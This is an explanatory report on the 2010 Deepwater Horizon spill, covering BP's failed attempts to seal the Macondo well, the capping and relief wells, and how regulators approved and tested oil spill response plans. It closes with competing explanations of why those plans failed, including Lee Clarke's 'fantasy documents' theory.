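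The robots started work about 20 hours after the explosion, but none of their attempts sealed the well. A Transocean supervisor testified that BP had waited partly because it feared that closing the well would force oil out sideways into the rock. The fire on the rig may also have kept ships away.

For nearly ten days, engineers trying to close one of the other rams pumped fluid to the wrong one. Transocean had changed the blowout preventer's plumbing without properly recording it, so the panel for the ram they were trying to close controlled a test ram that could not stop the flow. Harry Thierens, the BP vice president in charge of the work, wrote in notes at the time that he had "lost all faith in this BOP stack plumbing".

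The robots may also have supplied too little pressure, the weakness West Engineering had warned about in 2003. Oil, gas and sand were wearing away the parts that needed to close. After BP raised the preventer in September, investigators from the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas concluded that the drill pipe had buckled and was partly outside the reach of the blades.

### The dome and the tube

BP then planned to collect the oil by lowering a steel containment dome over the end of the broken riser and letting the oil rise through a pipe to a ship. It already owned domes that it had used on shallow-water leaks after Hurricanes Katrina and Rita. Within ten days of first considering the plan, BP had adapted a dome that weighed 98 tons and stood 40 feet tall.

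As the crew maneuvered the dome over the leak on May 7, hydrates blocked the opening at its top. Hydrates are lighter than water, and so many collected inside that the dome began to float toward the ships above. Engineers regained control and set it down on the seabed. BP had planned to pump warm water into the dome once it was in place but had not prepared for hydrates forming during installation.

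BP had told the Interior Department that the dome's chance of success was "Medium/High". Suttles later told the commission's staff that BP's engineers had put it at 50 percent at best, and outside experts said people in the industry widely expected hydrates to make it fail. Even if the dome had worked, BP could not have collected the 85 percent of the oil it predicted, because the ship could process only 15,000 barrels a day, about a quarter of the flow.

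The riser insertion tube, a four-inch pipe, avoided the hydrates because robots pushed it far enough into the broken riser to draw in oil and gas without seawater. Over nine days it collected an average of about 2,400 barrels a day, roughly 4 percent of the flow. BP had larger tubes ready on the seabed by May 23 but did not use them because it was about to start the top kill.

### The top kill and what BP concluded from it

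A top kill works only if crews pump mud into the blowout preventer faster than the escaping oil can carry it away. In a junk shot, they add golf balls, pieces of tire rubber and similar objects to clog the gaps where the oil is escaping. Both were standard techniques, but BP was using them a mile underwater on a well whose flow rate it did not know.

BP made three attempts on consecutive days:

| Date | Highest pumping rate (barrels of mud a minute) | Junk shots |
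|---|---|---|
| May 26 | 53 | None |
| May 27 | 25 | 15 |
| May 28 | 80 | 2 |

The final pumping rate was equivalent to more than 115,000 barrels a day, but the well kept flowing. BP's chief executive, Tony Hayward, had publicly put the chance of success at 60 to 70 percent. One contractor who worked on the operation told the commission's staff he had thought the chance was "tiny".

One of the well's steel casings had three sets of rupture disks, weak points that burst to relieve dangerous pressure. BP thought the disks had probably collapsed during the blowout and that the mud had escaped through the holes into the rock. If so, closing the well at the top would be dangerous, because oil could follow the same route and break through the seabed, where nobody could collect it. Something similar had happened off Santa Barbara, California, in 1969, when a crew closed a blowing well and oil came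 up through the surrounding seabed.

Government scientists accepted that the disks might have failed but doubted that much mud had gone through them. Several later gave the commission's staff a simpler explanation, which was that the well was flowing many times faster than the official 5,000 barrels a day and the oil had blown the mud back out.

This mistake probably prolonged the spill. Before the top kill, BP had told two cabinet secretaries that it might next put a second blowout preventer on top of the first. Afterwards, BP and the government ruled out closing the well and concentrated on collecting oil. BP did not begin serious planning for a cap until mid-June. Two weeks of flow at 55,000 barrels a day is 770,000 barrels, although BP captured some of that oil. Some of the time would have been needed anyway to check whether the well could hold the pressure before closing it.

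The government was in a poor position to challenge BP in May. The MMS had at most four or five employees in Houston overseeing the work. They checked procedures for safety but did not judge whether a method was likely to succeed. When Interior officials asked two MMS employees what they would do if the government took over, both said they would hire a major oil company. After the top kill, the national laboratories and scientists recruited by Energy Secretary Steven Chu scrutinized BP's work more closely.

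### Collecting oil, then closing the well

In early June, robots cut off the bent riser and placed a loose-fitting cap, the "top hat", over the stub. This time BP injected methanol to prevent hydrates. By June 8 the top hat was sending nearly 15,000 barrels a day to a ship. From June 16, a second vessel drew up to 10,000 more barrels a day from a pipe on the side of the preventer and burned them.

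The Department of Energy's *Deepwater Horizon Source Control* (2010), slides from June 30, gives a planned capacity of 40,000 to 53,000 barrels a day for early July, but the next production ship did not start work until July 12. BP blamed a shortage of suitable vessels, while a senior Coast Guard official said the company had not considered chartering ships from other firms until the government pushed it.

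The capping stack that stopped the flow was a smaller blowout preventer with three rams. BP had discussed a tight-fitting cap within a week of the explosion. Its crews rehearsed the installation on land and practiced removing bolts from the discarded riser. Robots had the stack in place by July 12, two days after they began.

The harder decision was whether to keep it closed. The government's Well Integrity Team calculated that about 100,000 barrels would have to leak into the rock before oil reached the seabed, and officials set a limit of 20,000. They also agreed in advance how to interpret the pressure at the top of the closed well:

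| Pressure (pounds per square inch) | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6,000 | Major damage likely | Reopen within 6 hours |
| 6,000 to 7,500 | Possible leak, or a depleted reservoir | Continue for 24 hours |
| Above 7,500 | Low risk of a leak | Continue for 48 hours |

BP closed the stack on July 15, and the pressure rose to just over 6,600 psi. One model implied a leak of about 3,500 barrels a day, and the science advisers agreed that BP should reopen the well. Rear Admiral Kevin Cook of the Coast Guard reminded everyone that they had already agreed to wait 24 hours in this case. The delay carried limited risk, because a leak of that size would take almost six days to reach the 20,000-barrel limit.

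A government scientist in Houston photographed the pressure graph with a phone and sent the photo to Paul Hsieh, a colleague at the US Geological Survey in California. Hsieh built a model of the reservoir overnight. It showed that the reservoir could have lost enough oil to explain the low pressure even if the well had no significant leak, and the well stayed closed.

In August, BP slowly pumped mud in from the top, followed by cement. This "static kill" used the same principle as the top kill but was much easier, because oil was no longer rushing up against the mud.

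The relief well sealed Macondo permanently. A crew drills a relief well from a second rig some distance away, steers it into the original hole deep underground, and pumps in mud and cement there. The method works even if the equipment at the wellhead is wrecked, but it is slow. BP started the first relief well on May 2 and, at Interior Secretary Ken Salazar's insistence, a backup on May 17. The first intersected Macondo nearly 18,000 feet down, and the government declared Macondo dead 140 days after drilling of the relief well began. Storms and the work on the cap caused part of that delay. Even if BP had needed only the 100 days Suttles expected, the relief well would have been ready around August 10, nearly four weeks after the cap stopped the flow.

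### Whether the risk justified standing equipment

BP's main defence was that nothing like this had happened before. Spokesman David Nicholas called the accident "clearly unprecedented" in a story carried by the Lawrence Journal-World. The New York Times (2010) quotes Andrew Gowers, BP's communications chief, as saying the company was "inventing new technologies on the go". The accident was unprecedented in its depth, and a company cannot keep equipment ready for every conceivable accident.

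Even a small chance of a blowout like Deepwater Horizon's could have justified preparing for one. In July 2010, four other oil companies committed $1 billion to a shared system for containing deepwater blowouts. BP eventually put its own costs from the spill at more than $60 billion. If such a system had halved that loss, it would have saved roughly $30 billion. It would therefore have been worth buying if the chance of such a blowout during the system's life was at least 1 in 30.

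Suppose also that companies drill 100 deepwater wells a year and the equipment lasts 20 years. At the MMS's rate of one blowout per 387 wells, those 2,000 wells would have about five blowouts. The equipment would be worth buying if at least one blowout in 155 turned into another Macondo. Even if the true share were one in 155, there would be a 78 percent chance of no such disaster among the 39 blowouts from 1992 to 2006. The industry's clean record was therefore very weak evidence about whether the equipment was worth buying.

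The result depends on the costs:

| Loss from a long blowout | Cost of equipment over 20 years | Share of blowouts that would justify it | Chance of seeing none in 39 at that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $1 billion | 1 in 155 | 78% |
| $60 billion | $3 billion, with upkeep | 1 in 52 | 47% |
| $3 billion | $1 billion | 1 in 8 | Less than 1% |

The last row is the most favourable to BP. Nobody knew before 2010 that a blowout could cost $60 billion, and a planner might have used the cost of the Exxon Valdez spill instead, which was roughly $3 billion for Exxon in cleanup and government settlements. On that assumption, the equipment looks like a waste of money. But BP's own worst case was 250,000 barrels a day, about as much as the Exxon Valdez spilled in total. A planner who believed that figure could not reasonably have expected a month-long blowout to cost the same as one tanker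 spill.

BP and other operators were also already paying contractors to keep large fleets of skimmers ready for a deepwater blowout, despite its low likelihood. Its rarity alone therefore cannot explain why nobody had prepared a cap.

Some useful preparation would have cost far less than $1 billion. BP could have worked out on paper how hydrates would affect a dome, or kept an accurate record of the preventer's plumbing. The one pressure sensor on the original preventer was accurate only to within 400 pounds per square inch, while those on the capping stack were accurate to within two. Engineers could also have checked whether the well would survive being closed after a blowout while they were designing it. A well control contractor for BP told the commission's staff that the industry did not normally do this.

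## How regulators approved and tested the plans

The MMS approved BP's plan even though it included no method for closing a deepwater well and greatly overestimated how much oil skimmers could collect. A careful reviewer could have noticed the missing method, but the overestimate was harder to catch because BP had used the agency's own formula.

### A plan's route through the Gulf office

The Minerals Management Service's *Regional and Subregional Oil Spill Response Plans* (2006), a notice to Gulf operators, outlined a plan with 22 sections and ten appendices. It replaced the agency's 2002 notice of the same title, which had nearly the same outline. Companies could arrange the material differently if they added a table showing where each required section was. They sent one copy to the Plans Section of the regional office in New Orleans, preferably on a CD-ROM indexed in the order of the outline.

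Several features of BP's plan came from the MMS's outline. BP and Shell both promised "easy-to-follow instructions" in their opening guides because the MMS had asked for them in those words, so the agency was responsible for some of the wording the two plans shared. Under source control, the MMS told operators to "briefly describe the general procedures", and BP did so in a single page. The MMS asked for oceanographic and weather information only in "subregional" plans, so BP could leave that appendix empty.

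An operator whose drilling might affect Florida could not rely on its regional plan and had to write a subregional plan for the site or for a group of nearby leases. BP did not have to write one for Macondo, although the response to the spill eventually reached northwest Florida.

The notice also told companies not to submit contractors' manuals "as a substitute for the individual organizing and planning necessary". The MMS nevertheless accepted five nearly identical plans that one consultancy had worked on.

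### What the reviewers checked

There are two accounts of how the MMS reviewed a plan. According to the US Coast Guard team, officials first did a "completeness review" to check that it had all the required parts, then looked more thoroughly at key ones such as the worst-case scenario.

Ten days after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar set up a safety board whose three members included the department's acting inspector general. In the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Report to Secretary of the Interior Ken Salazar* (2010), the board found that Gulf reviewers did little analysis and left worst-case calculations and contact details unverified. Some of the agency's spill coordinators told investigators that the process was designed to check that sections were there, not that they were accurate.

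BP's plan fits the board's account better. A thorough review of the worst-case scenario should have turned up the missing flow calculation, which the rules required. Checking that an item is there is also very different from checking that it is true or would work:

| Part of BP's plan | Was it there? | Was it accurate? | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case flow | Yes | Impossible to check without BP's calculation | Yes, as an upper limit |
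| Outside experts | Yes | No, one had died in 2005 | Only in part |
| Skimming capacity | Yes | It followed the official formula | No, skimmers recovered far less |
| Source control | Yes | It described leaks on a platform | No, it had no method for a deepwater blowout |

The reviewers were lax even about missing items. The 2006 notice asked for the name of every member of the spill management team, but BP's plan listed "TBD" for most posts. The Code of Federal Regulations allowed members to be designated "by name or position", so BP may have complied with the regulation while ignoring the notice. The regulation also required an equipment inventory in an appendix, but BP's appendix did not contain one.

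### Updates and self-certification

After approval, an operator had to review its plan at least every two years and submit any changes, or tell the MMS in writing that there were none. It had to submit a revision within 15 days if its response capability fell significantly, its worst case changed significantly, it switched contractors, or the government made a significant change to the area plan.

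The Gulf office had about 170 plans to review on this two-year cycle, many of them longer than 500 pages. That is about one plan every three working days, or 170 pages per working day if each plan is 500 pages. A small team could read that much, but testing phone numbers and redoing flow calculations would take far longer.

An operator could use a facility for up to two years while it waited for approval of its plan if it certified in writing that it could respond to a worst-case discharge "to the maximum extent practicable". It also had to show that it had contracts for people and equipment, and include confirmation from the contractors.

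BP did not need this exception at Macondo because it already had an approved regional plan. But the exception shows that a slow MMS review of a spill plan would not necessarily have delayed drilling.

### Two verdicts on BP's approval

In its *Final Report* (2011), the Oil Spill Commission criticized the way the MMS approved BP's plan. The commission said the agency did no additional analysis, did not circulate the plan to other agencies and did not invite public comment. The law did not require it to do any of these things.

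The US Coast Guard team concluded that BP's arrangements conformed to federal regulations. It wrote that, from a planning standpoint, the arrangements "should have been adequate" to contain the oil and prevent significant environmental damage.

These findings are compatible because the commission judged how the MMS made its decision, while the Coast Guard team compared the plan with the official standard. Under that standard, BP had almost twice the skimming capacity it needed, so an official who checked every calculation could still have approved the plan. But the standard overstated how much oil skimmers recover, which meant that a plan could meet it and still fail in a real spill.

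The Coast Guard team's verdict was still generous. BP had left out the supporting calculations and said little about how it would keep working for 30 days, though the rules required both. Operators also had to explain how they would store enough recovered oil for skimming "to continue without interruption", but BP's listed skimmers would have filled its storage in about 15 hours. The team included an official from the bureau that replaced the MMS, and the Coast Guard's manual says such reviews are not meant to assign blame.

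The MMS could also have gone beyond the formula. The regulations allowed its regional supervisor to demand extra information from an operator, and to order a performance test if a skimmer's claimed capacity was inconsistent with other data.

Under a 2007 agreement, the Coast Guard, the agency best placed to comment, could review any offshore operator's spill plan. It did not comment on BP's, and the team found evidence that it had not recently reviewed any such plan in the Gulf. The safety board added that the MMS did not tell the Coast Guard when new plans arrived, and that the Environmental Protection Agency took no part in the reviews.

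The Coast Guard approved a separate plan for the Deepwater Horizon itself, but that plan covered only oil stored on the rig. Many Coast Guard staff, including some in prominent posts during the response, told the review team that they had never seen BP's plan, under which the company had chosen the equipment they were using.

Public comment would probably have removed the embarrassing errors, since reporters and campaigners found them within weeks of the explosion. Outsiders would have been less likely to challenge the skimming figures, because they would have had to know that the official formula left out how much oil reaches a skimmer.

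### Staff, skills and incentives

According to a 2007 consultants' report cited by the U.S. Department of the Interior board, offshore oil production had risen 185 percent since 1982, while the MMS's staff had shrunk by 36 percent since 1983. Production per employee had therefore more than quadrupled.

The board's figures for the Gulf show how thinly the agency spread its people:

| Measure | Figure |
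|---|---|
| Inspectors in the Gulf | 55 for about 3,000 facilities |
| Inspectors in the Pacific | 5 for 23 facilities |
| Requests to modify drilling permits, New Orleans district | 1,246 in 2005, 2,136 in 2009 |
| Gulf inspections by one person working alone | 41% in 2009 |

By law, the MMS had to inspect each facility every year. In the Gulf, this meant about one facility a week for each inspector, not counting repeat visits to drilling rigs. Inspectors also did work for three other federal agencies without reimbursement, and some investigated accidents.

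The agency had no formal training or certification program for inspectors, and almost half of those who answered the board's survey thought their training was insufficient. Some inspectors relied on company representatives to explain the equipment they were inspecting. The board also doubted that the Gulf officials who reviewed spill plans were qualified to do so.

The shortage of expertise continued into the emergency. Legal Planet's *BP Deep Water Horizon Oil Commission Takes on All Sides* (2010) reports that one of the few MMS employees overseeing BP's work in Houston compared the experience to standing in a hurricane.

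Fines were small compared with operating costs. The MMS could fine a company at most $35,000 per violation per day, while many operators spent $500,000 to $1 million a day running a facility. In 2009 it cited 2,298 violations and referred 87 of them for fines. It collected $919,000 that year, about what a large facility would lose by shutting down for one day. Inspectors could also impose a stronger sanction by ordering a shutdown, and they closed whole facilities in the Gulf 121 times in 2009.

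Engineers told the board that some operators got around refusals by telephoning one district office after another until someone approved their request. During the 2010 drilling suspension, one office told an operator to wait, and another then gave it permission. Officials eventually told the operator not to drill.

The agency also had a reason to let drilling continue. According to Grossman (2011), Interior Secretary James Watt created it in 1982 to promote offshore drilling, and it collected revenue from the start.

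Some environmental staff told the board that managers had changed or played down their findings to speed up approvals. In some cases, performance ratings and bonuses reportedly depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or development approvals.

These complaints are about environmental reviews, and most of the staffing figures are about inspections and permits, so both are indirect evidence about spill plans. The board did not report that anyone rushed BP's plan through to protect revenue, and an operator could keep working while its plan was under review. The reviewers' lack of expertise and the flawed formula are enough to explain why they approved the plan.

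### Equipment inspections and drills

Approval was not supposed to be the only check. The Code of Federal Regulations also required companies to maintain their response equipment and practice using it:

| Test | How often | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Company's inspection of response equipment | Monthly | Whether the equipment was in working order |
| Notification exercise at each facility staffed around the clock | Yearly | Whether staff could reach the person in charge |
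| Tabletop exercise | Yearly | How managers organized, communicated and made decisions |
| Deployment of equipment kept on shore | Yearly | Whether crews could launch and run it |
| Exercise of the entire plan, in parts if preferred | Every three years | All of the above, over a range of scenarios |
| Unannounced drill by the MMS | "Periodically" | General preparedness |

Several of these tests were easier than they sound. A company had to operate each type of equipment once every three years, but not every machine. It could also get credit for an exercise run by its contractor. The company had to give the MMS 30 days' notice of a tabletop or deployment exercise so that officials could watch. Managers were not allowed to know the scenario for a tabletop exercise beforehand, which made it more realistic.

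In each three-year cycle, one exercise had to simulate the company's worst-case discharge and another had to simulate a large continuous spill, so in principle BP's managers should have rehearsed something like Macondo. But the rules did not require a company to measure oil recovery in any exercise. If players in a tabletop exercise assume that skimmers will perform at the capacity stated in the plan, they "recover" all the oil. Running a skimmer in clean water shows that the pump works, but not how much oil the skimmer would encounter in a spill.

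A drill that simulated 30 days of flow would also have forced managers to face the questions about storage, boom and crews that BP's plan left open. The rules did not say how many simulated days an exercise had to cover.

The MMS had to review the contractors' inventories periodically to make sure they could meet the "cumulative needs" of all the companies that relied on them. The regulation did not define this phrase. If it meant one worst-case spill at a time, the equipment the contractors listed was easily enough. The safety board found that, before starting an equipment inspection, MMS inspectors did not verify that the contractors' equipment listed in a plan was present and available.

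The agency's ordinary inspections were rarely a surprise either. It had to give 24 hours' notice before visiting facilities covered by Coast Guard security rules. A 2007 directive called for warnings at other facilities 20 minutes and 5 minutes before arrival. Several inspectors said operators stopped work in some areas during inspections. Ninety percent of those who answered the board's survey saw a critical need for more unannounced inspections.

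### The national exercises

The Coast Guard also ran national exercises for spills too large for a region to handle alone. It held the first in Philadelphia in 1997, followed by others in Alaska in 1998, the Gulf in 2002, California in 2004, the New Madrid earthquake zone in 2007 and northern New England in March 2010.

The government rehearsed a blowout at a Gulf well in a 2002 exercise, eight years before Macondo. The US Coast Guard team singled out two lessons from the official report on that exercise. Commanders needed a plan for handling visits by politicians and senior executives, and a mandatory procedure for testing technologies that vendors offered them. The plan and the procedure were both still lacking in 2010. These were useful management lessons, but they did not address how to stop a well or how much oil skimmers could recover.

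The 2002 report had warned that recording a lesson was not enough and that someone had to put it into practice and test the result. The Coast Guard team found that this often did not happen, after real spills as well as exercises:

- **Cape Mohican, 1996:** A military reserve ship spilled about 40,000 gallons of fuel oil into San Francisco Bay. The subsequent review made 35 recommendations. The Coast Guard team thought that six of them might have helped in 2010, including clearer decisions about which sensitive areas to protect.
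- **Cosco Busan, 2007:** A container ship hit the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and spilled more than 53,000 gallons. Among that review's 190 recommendations was that the Coast Guard should not announce how much oil had spilled until it was relatively certain. In April 2010 it published early figures anyway and revised them twice within a week.

The Coast Guard had no independent program to ensure that it carried out such recommendations. Senior politicians and officials were also largely absent from the rehearsals. Only one senior Homeland Security official took part in the New England exercise, a month before the explosion, and she later said the experience had been invaluable during the response.

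Even a well-attended exercise would have had limits. The Coast Guard team noted that past exercises had not reproduced the political demands of a real disaster. During the 2010 response, officials competed for boom and skimmers, and some judged success by how many feet of boom their area had, whether or not the boom suited the water there.

### Why area plans left out large blowouts

The Oil Pollution Act required each area plan, together with the national plan, to be adequate to remove a worst-case discharge from an offshore facility in or near the area. But the blowout scenario in the plan for southeast Louisiana was less than a tenth the size of BP's worst case, and most of the other Gulf area plans had no blowout scenario.

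MMS rules required a company's plan to be "consistent" with the area plan. Comparing the two for southeast Louisiana would have shown that they assumed very different blowouts, but nobody was routinely assigned to do this. The Coast Guard oversaw the area plans but did not routinely read the companies' plans. The MMS approved the companies' plans and had no duty to fix the area plans.

The area committees also assumed that companies had dealt with the worst case. According to the US Coast Guard team, the committees relied too heavily on company plans to provide enough equipment. BP, in turn, relied on the area plan for shoreline protection, so each side was counting on work that the other had not done.

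A lack of contact between the two sides cannot fully explain this, because attendance records show that the MMS, the oil industry and spill contractors came regularly to meetings of the New Orleans area committee. They could have supplied the worst-case figures in company plans, but the committee met only seven times in ten years, and its minutes contain no reference to a schedule for testing the equipment in its plan. The committee in Mobile, Alabama, was more active for a while and met six times between 2006 and 2008 to build a digital plan with maps of sensitive areas.

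Local governments were largely absent from the planning. Federal and state officials thought local officials had been invited to the New Orleans committee, but local officials said they had never heard of it. Many first learned how the government responds to spills when oil approached their coasts in 2010.

The Coast Guard had also let its planning skills decline. Over the previous decade it had taken on more homeland security work and cut its planning staff, and officers did not see a planning post as an important career step. Because spill prevention had succeeded, fewer people had experience of large spills. Headquarters gave the area committees little substantive guidance on how to write their plans.

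After the Cosco Busan spill, headquarters told local commanders to update their area plans and prepare for worst-case discharges. The Coast Guard team found that, with few exceptions, the Gulf committees had not significantly updated their plans or developed realistic worst-case scenarios.

The committees also never did what the team calls a gap analysis, which means listing the places that need protection, working out the boom and crews each would need, and comparing the total with what is available. Some Gulf plans did not identify sensitive areas, and others listed them without ranking them. A gap analysis for BP's worst case would probably have revealed the boom shortage of 2010 in advance.

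## Competing explanations of why the plans failed

BP and its contractors lost control of a well, and the plans for dealing with the oil then did little good. An explanation of the blowout does not necessarily explain why the plans failed, because a company that drills recklessly can still have a good cleanup plan.

The main explanations of why the plans failed make different predictions:

| Explanation | Main proponents | What we should see if it is right |
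|---|---|---|
| BP was careless | Rival oil companies, and investigators of BP's earlier accidents | Rivals had better plans |
| The whole industry was complacent | National Commission | Companies with strong safety systems had better plans |
| Congress, several administrations and the industry kept the regulator weak | National Commission | More staff and authority would have stopped the plans |
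| The rule rewarded equipment that officials could count | Coast Guard review team | Plans complied with the rule and failed anyway |
| The plans' main work was to reassure | Lee Clarke, a sociologist | The plans were little help in the disaster |

### BP's safety record

The case against BP begins with accidents ten years before the spill. The National Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its final report, calls the company's safety lapses chronic. In 2000, BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland had three potentially deadly accidents in two weeks. In 2003, a gas line ruptured on a North Sea platform where BP had illegally let pipes corrode. In 2005, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. In 2006, a badly maintained pipeline in Alaska leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil, possibly for five days before anyone noticed.

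Investigators of the Texas City explosion found that BP focused on occupational safety (preventing slips, sprains and other injuries to workers) and neglected process safety (keeping dangerous equipment and materials under control). BP reported that its injury and spill rates had fallen by about 75 percent since 1999. Over the same period, it twice set targets for 25 percent budget cuts while much of the Texas City refinery was in disrepair. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had failed to learn from Grangemouth.

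BP's own failings could easily explain the 17 unfilled posts in its spill roster, but they would not explain why its rivals' plans were nearly identical. Shell's roster was fuller, but its estimate of what skimmers could recover was no more realistic.

BP's record in the Gulf does not clearly set it apart either. The commission says the company's recent drilling record there was reportedly excellent. It also lists 79 accidents from 1996 to 2009 in which Gulf operators lost control of a well. BP appears five times under its own name, Chevron four times, Shell once, and ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips not at all. These counts are hard to interpret because they aren't adjusted for how many wells each company drilled.

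BP's carelessness explains the blowout better than it explains the plan, and BP's contractors shared the blame for the blowout. The commission concluded that BP, Halliburton and Transocean had made a series of decisions that saved time and money without fully appreciating the risks. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests. When Transocean surveyed its crews a few weeks before the explosion, 46 percent of respondents thought some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

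### A complacent industry

The commission saw the contractors' mistakes as evidence about the whole industry. It told the House Natural Resources Committee that the failures of risk management were so systematic that they "place in doubt the safety culture of the entire industry". Halliburton and Transocean work for operators around the world, so their practices can't be unique to BP. Halliburton had also cemented the Montara well off Australia, where the cement seal failed too. The Australian inquiry declined to criticize Halliburton because the operator controlled the work.

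The commission reported that from 2004 to 2009, offshore workers died more than four times as often per hour worked in US waters as in European waters, even though many of the same companies operated in both. It concluded that the danger depends on culture and regulation and is not simply inherent in the business.

This is weaker evidence about blowouts than it looks. Death rates combine ordinary workplace accidents with process safety failures, and BP had already shown that a company can reduce workplace accidents while neglecting process safety. If the same companies did better in Europe, the difference may be due as much to the regulators as to the companies.

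Complacency is consistent with five of the world's largest oil companies accepting much the same spill plan, but it doesn't easily explain ExxonMobil's case. After the Exxon Valdez spill, the company introduced an 11-part management system that covered emergency preparedness as well as design, maintenance and accident investigation. The commission called the reported improvements impressive, and ExxonMobil reported no spills from its ships between 2006 and 2009. Yet its Gulf response plan was one of the five, so a company could apparently take accident prevention seriously and still neglect its plan for cleaning up a spill.

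The commission's examples of how a dangerous industry can reform are also about prevention. They support its hopes for safer drilling but offer little guidance on writing a better cleanup plan. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost a submarine outside combat about once every three years. After the USS Thresher sank with 129 people aboard, the Navy took 54 days to set up a program called SUBSAFE, which made one group responsible for cost and schedule, another for approving designs, and a third for enforcing safety. By the time of the commission's report, the Navy had lost no submarine certified under the program. Airlines cut major accidents from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while flying at least ten times as much.

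### A weak regulator

The commission also blamed decades of political decisions that left the MMS short of money, expertise and power. Grossman quotes its statement that industry had "regularly and intensely resisted" attempts to increase oversight. On this view, the reviewers in New Orleans did poor work because Congress and successive administrations had never given them the means to do better.

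The American Petroleum Institute (API) was the industry's main lobbyist and also wrote many of its technical standards, which the Interior Department adopted as regulations. Industry representatives told the commission that these standards were increasingly set at the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could already meet. API also spent years opposing an MMS proposal to make each operator show that it had a complete safety management system. Britain had adopted this approach after the Piper Alpha platform fire killed 167 people in 1988. The Interior Department announced its own requirement in September 2010, almost two decades after Britain's.

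More staff would probably have caught the listing of a turtle expert who had died, the empty roster and the missing flow calculation. They would have found it harder to reject BP's skimming figures, which followed the official formula. Even the Coast Guard's review team, which included veterans of large spills, concluded after the response had failed that the plan met the government's standards.

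The MMS could already have demanded more than the formula required, so a lack of legal authority was not the main obstacle. Political weakness better explains why poor rules survived. A stronger agency might have rewritten the formula, or refused to exempt exploratory wells from the requirement to describe a blowout. API's resistance is only indirect evidence for this explanation, because the disputes the commission describes were mostly about drilling safety, not spill plans.

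### A rule that counted pumps

According to the U.S. Coast Guard team, the capacity formula gave companies poor incentives. A contractor could not claim more capacity by getting better at finding thick oil. The team wanted the formula to include the amount of oil a skimmer encounters, partly to give contractors a reason to develop better equipment.

Evidence from the spill strongly supports this explanation. The skimming capacity at the scene exceeded what the plans required, but skimmers recovered only 3 or 4 percent of the oil. The formula also left out methods that turned out to matter more, such as burning. On June 18 alone, crews carried out 16 burns that removed about 2.5 million gallons (nearly 60,000 barrels), or about one day's flow from the well.

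But oil companies made similar promises before the rule existed. The plans for Prince William Sound in Alaska, which predated the Oil Pollution Act, also described a cleanup that would recover most of the oil.

### The Alaska plans and Clarke's theory

The Alyeska Pipeline Service Company ran the oil terminal at Valdez and had to submit a spill plan to the state. According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Tragedy in Alaska*, Alyeska added a scenario in 1987 for a "highly unlikely" spill of 8.4 million gallons, 30 miles from Valdez. Responders would surround the oil with boom, skim it, and burn or disperse the rest. The Exxon Valdez spill two years later was close to this scenario in both location and size. The ship ran aground 25 miles from the port and spilled 10.1 million gallons by the federation's count, or about 11 million by the commission's.

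Clarke went to Alaska to study the response. In the Valdez public library he found that the town had a plan for a nuclear attack but none for a large oil spill. He recalls in *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* that he later told a former oil worker that the industry's plans "read like fantasy documents".

The figures Clarke cites from the industry's plans show what he meant. They account for 4,000 barrels of oil, a fiftieth of the 8.4-million-gallon spill:

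| What planners expected to happen | Barrels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to weathering and evaporation | 400 | 10% |
| Skimmed at sea | 1,000 | 25% |
| Dispersed | 1,000 | 25% |
| Reaches shore, then recovered | 1,500 | 37.5% |
| Not recovered | 100 | 2.5% |

Planners therefore expected to collect 2,500 barrels, or more than 60 percent. Clarke found no basis for these assumptions in experience with real spills. The planners had taken them from small spills in sheltered water, where cleanup can succeed, and applied them to a large spill with little change.

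The phrase became the center of a book. Clarke, in *Mission Improbable* (1999), compared oil spill plans with plans for nuclear war and reactor accidents. The argument can be set out in five steps, with help from a review of the book by the sociologist Guillén (2001):

1. Some technologies can fail in ways that nobody knows how to handle. Engineers know how to build huge tankers, but methods of cleaning up after them are still primitive.
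2. The organizations that run these technologies have to produce plans anyway, because regulators, courts, local governments and the public demand them.
3. Planners who have no relevant experience borrow from a disaster they do understand. Electric utilities planned for nuclear accidents with methods that had worked after storms.
4. The borrowed experience makes an unknown danger look like a measurable and acceptable risk.
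5. The finished plan persuades outsiders that experts have the danger under control, although it cannot guide anyone through the real event.

Most of the disagreement should be over the third step. All planning extrapolates from the past, so basing a plan on a smaller disaster doesn't by itself make it a fantasy. The plan becomes one when the larger disaster differs in a way that makes its methods fail. Skimmers can collect oil spilled in a harbor, where it stays put and fairly thick, but on the open sea it spreads until they can hardly collect it.

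Clarke's argument does not require a conspiracy. Guillén emphasizes that fantasy documents come out of conflicts among companies, agencies, consultants, protesters and courts, and that executives do not simply invent them. His favorite example from Clarke's book is the US Postal Service's plan for operating after a nuclear war. The plan specified chains of command and transport, but members of Congress asked who would still be alive to write letters.

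### BP's plan as a test of Clarke's theory

While the Macondo well was still flowing, Clarke guessed that BP had assumed methods from shallow water would work as well in deep water. This was a good guess, since BP's page on source control suited a leak on a platform, and its first containment dome came from shallow-water work after hurricanes. Clarke also guessed that BP had never modeled anything close to a worst case. This was only half right, because BP had planned for a larger flow than the real one but had not worked through a blowout lasting months.

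Clarke defined a successful response as recovering 20 percent of the oil, said nobody had ever achieved this on open water, and predicted that BP would not either. Skimmers recovered about 3 percent. Devices at the well captured another 17 percent, which brings the total to Clarke's threshold, but BP had to build most of those devices during the spill. Clarke underestimated burning, which he called trivial but which removed more oil than skimming did.

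In *Blowout in the Gulf*, Freudenburg and Gramling (2011) considered BP's plan pure fantasy. A commentary from RSIS (2010), a school of international studies in Singapore, attributed the trouble to "paper plans", noting that BP had planned for an emergency.

In spiked's *Why BP is not very slick in an emergency* (2010), the sociologist Frank Furedi blamed a culture so averse to risk that companies put on a show of managing it. He argued that the oil companies had mentioned walruses to look friendly to the environment. He is probably wrong about the walruses, since the commission traced BP's passage to text copied from government websites, and an animal that lives in the Gulf would have suited that purpose better. As a remedy, Furedi wants managers to follow fewer rules and use more judgment, while Clarke wants companies and governments to discuss the dangers openly.

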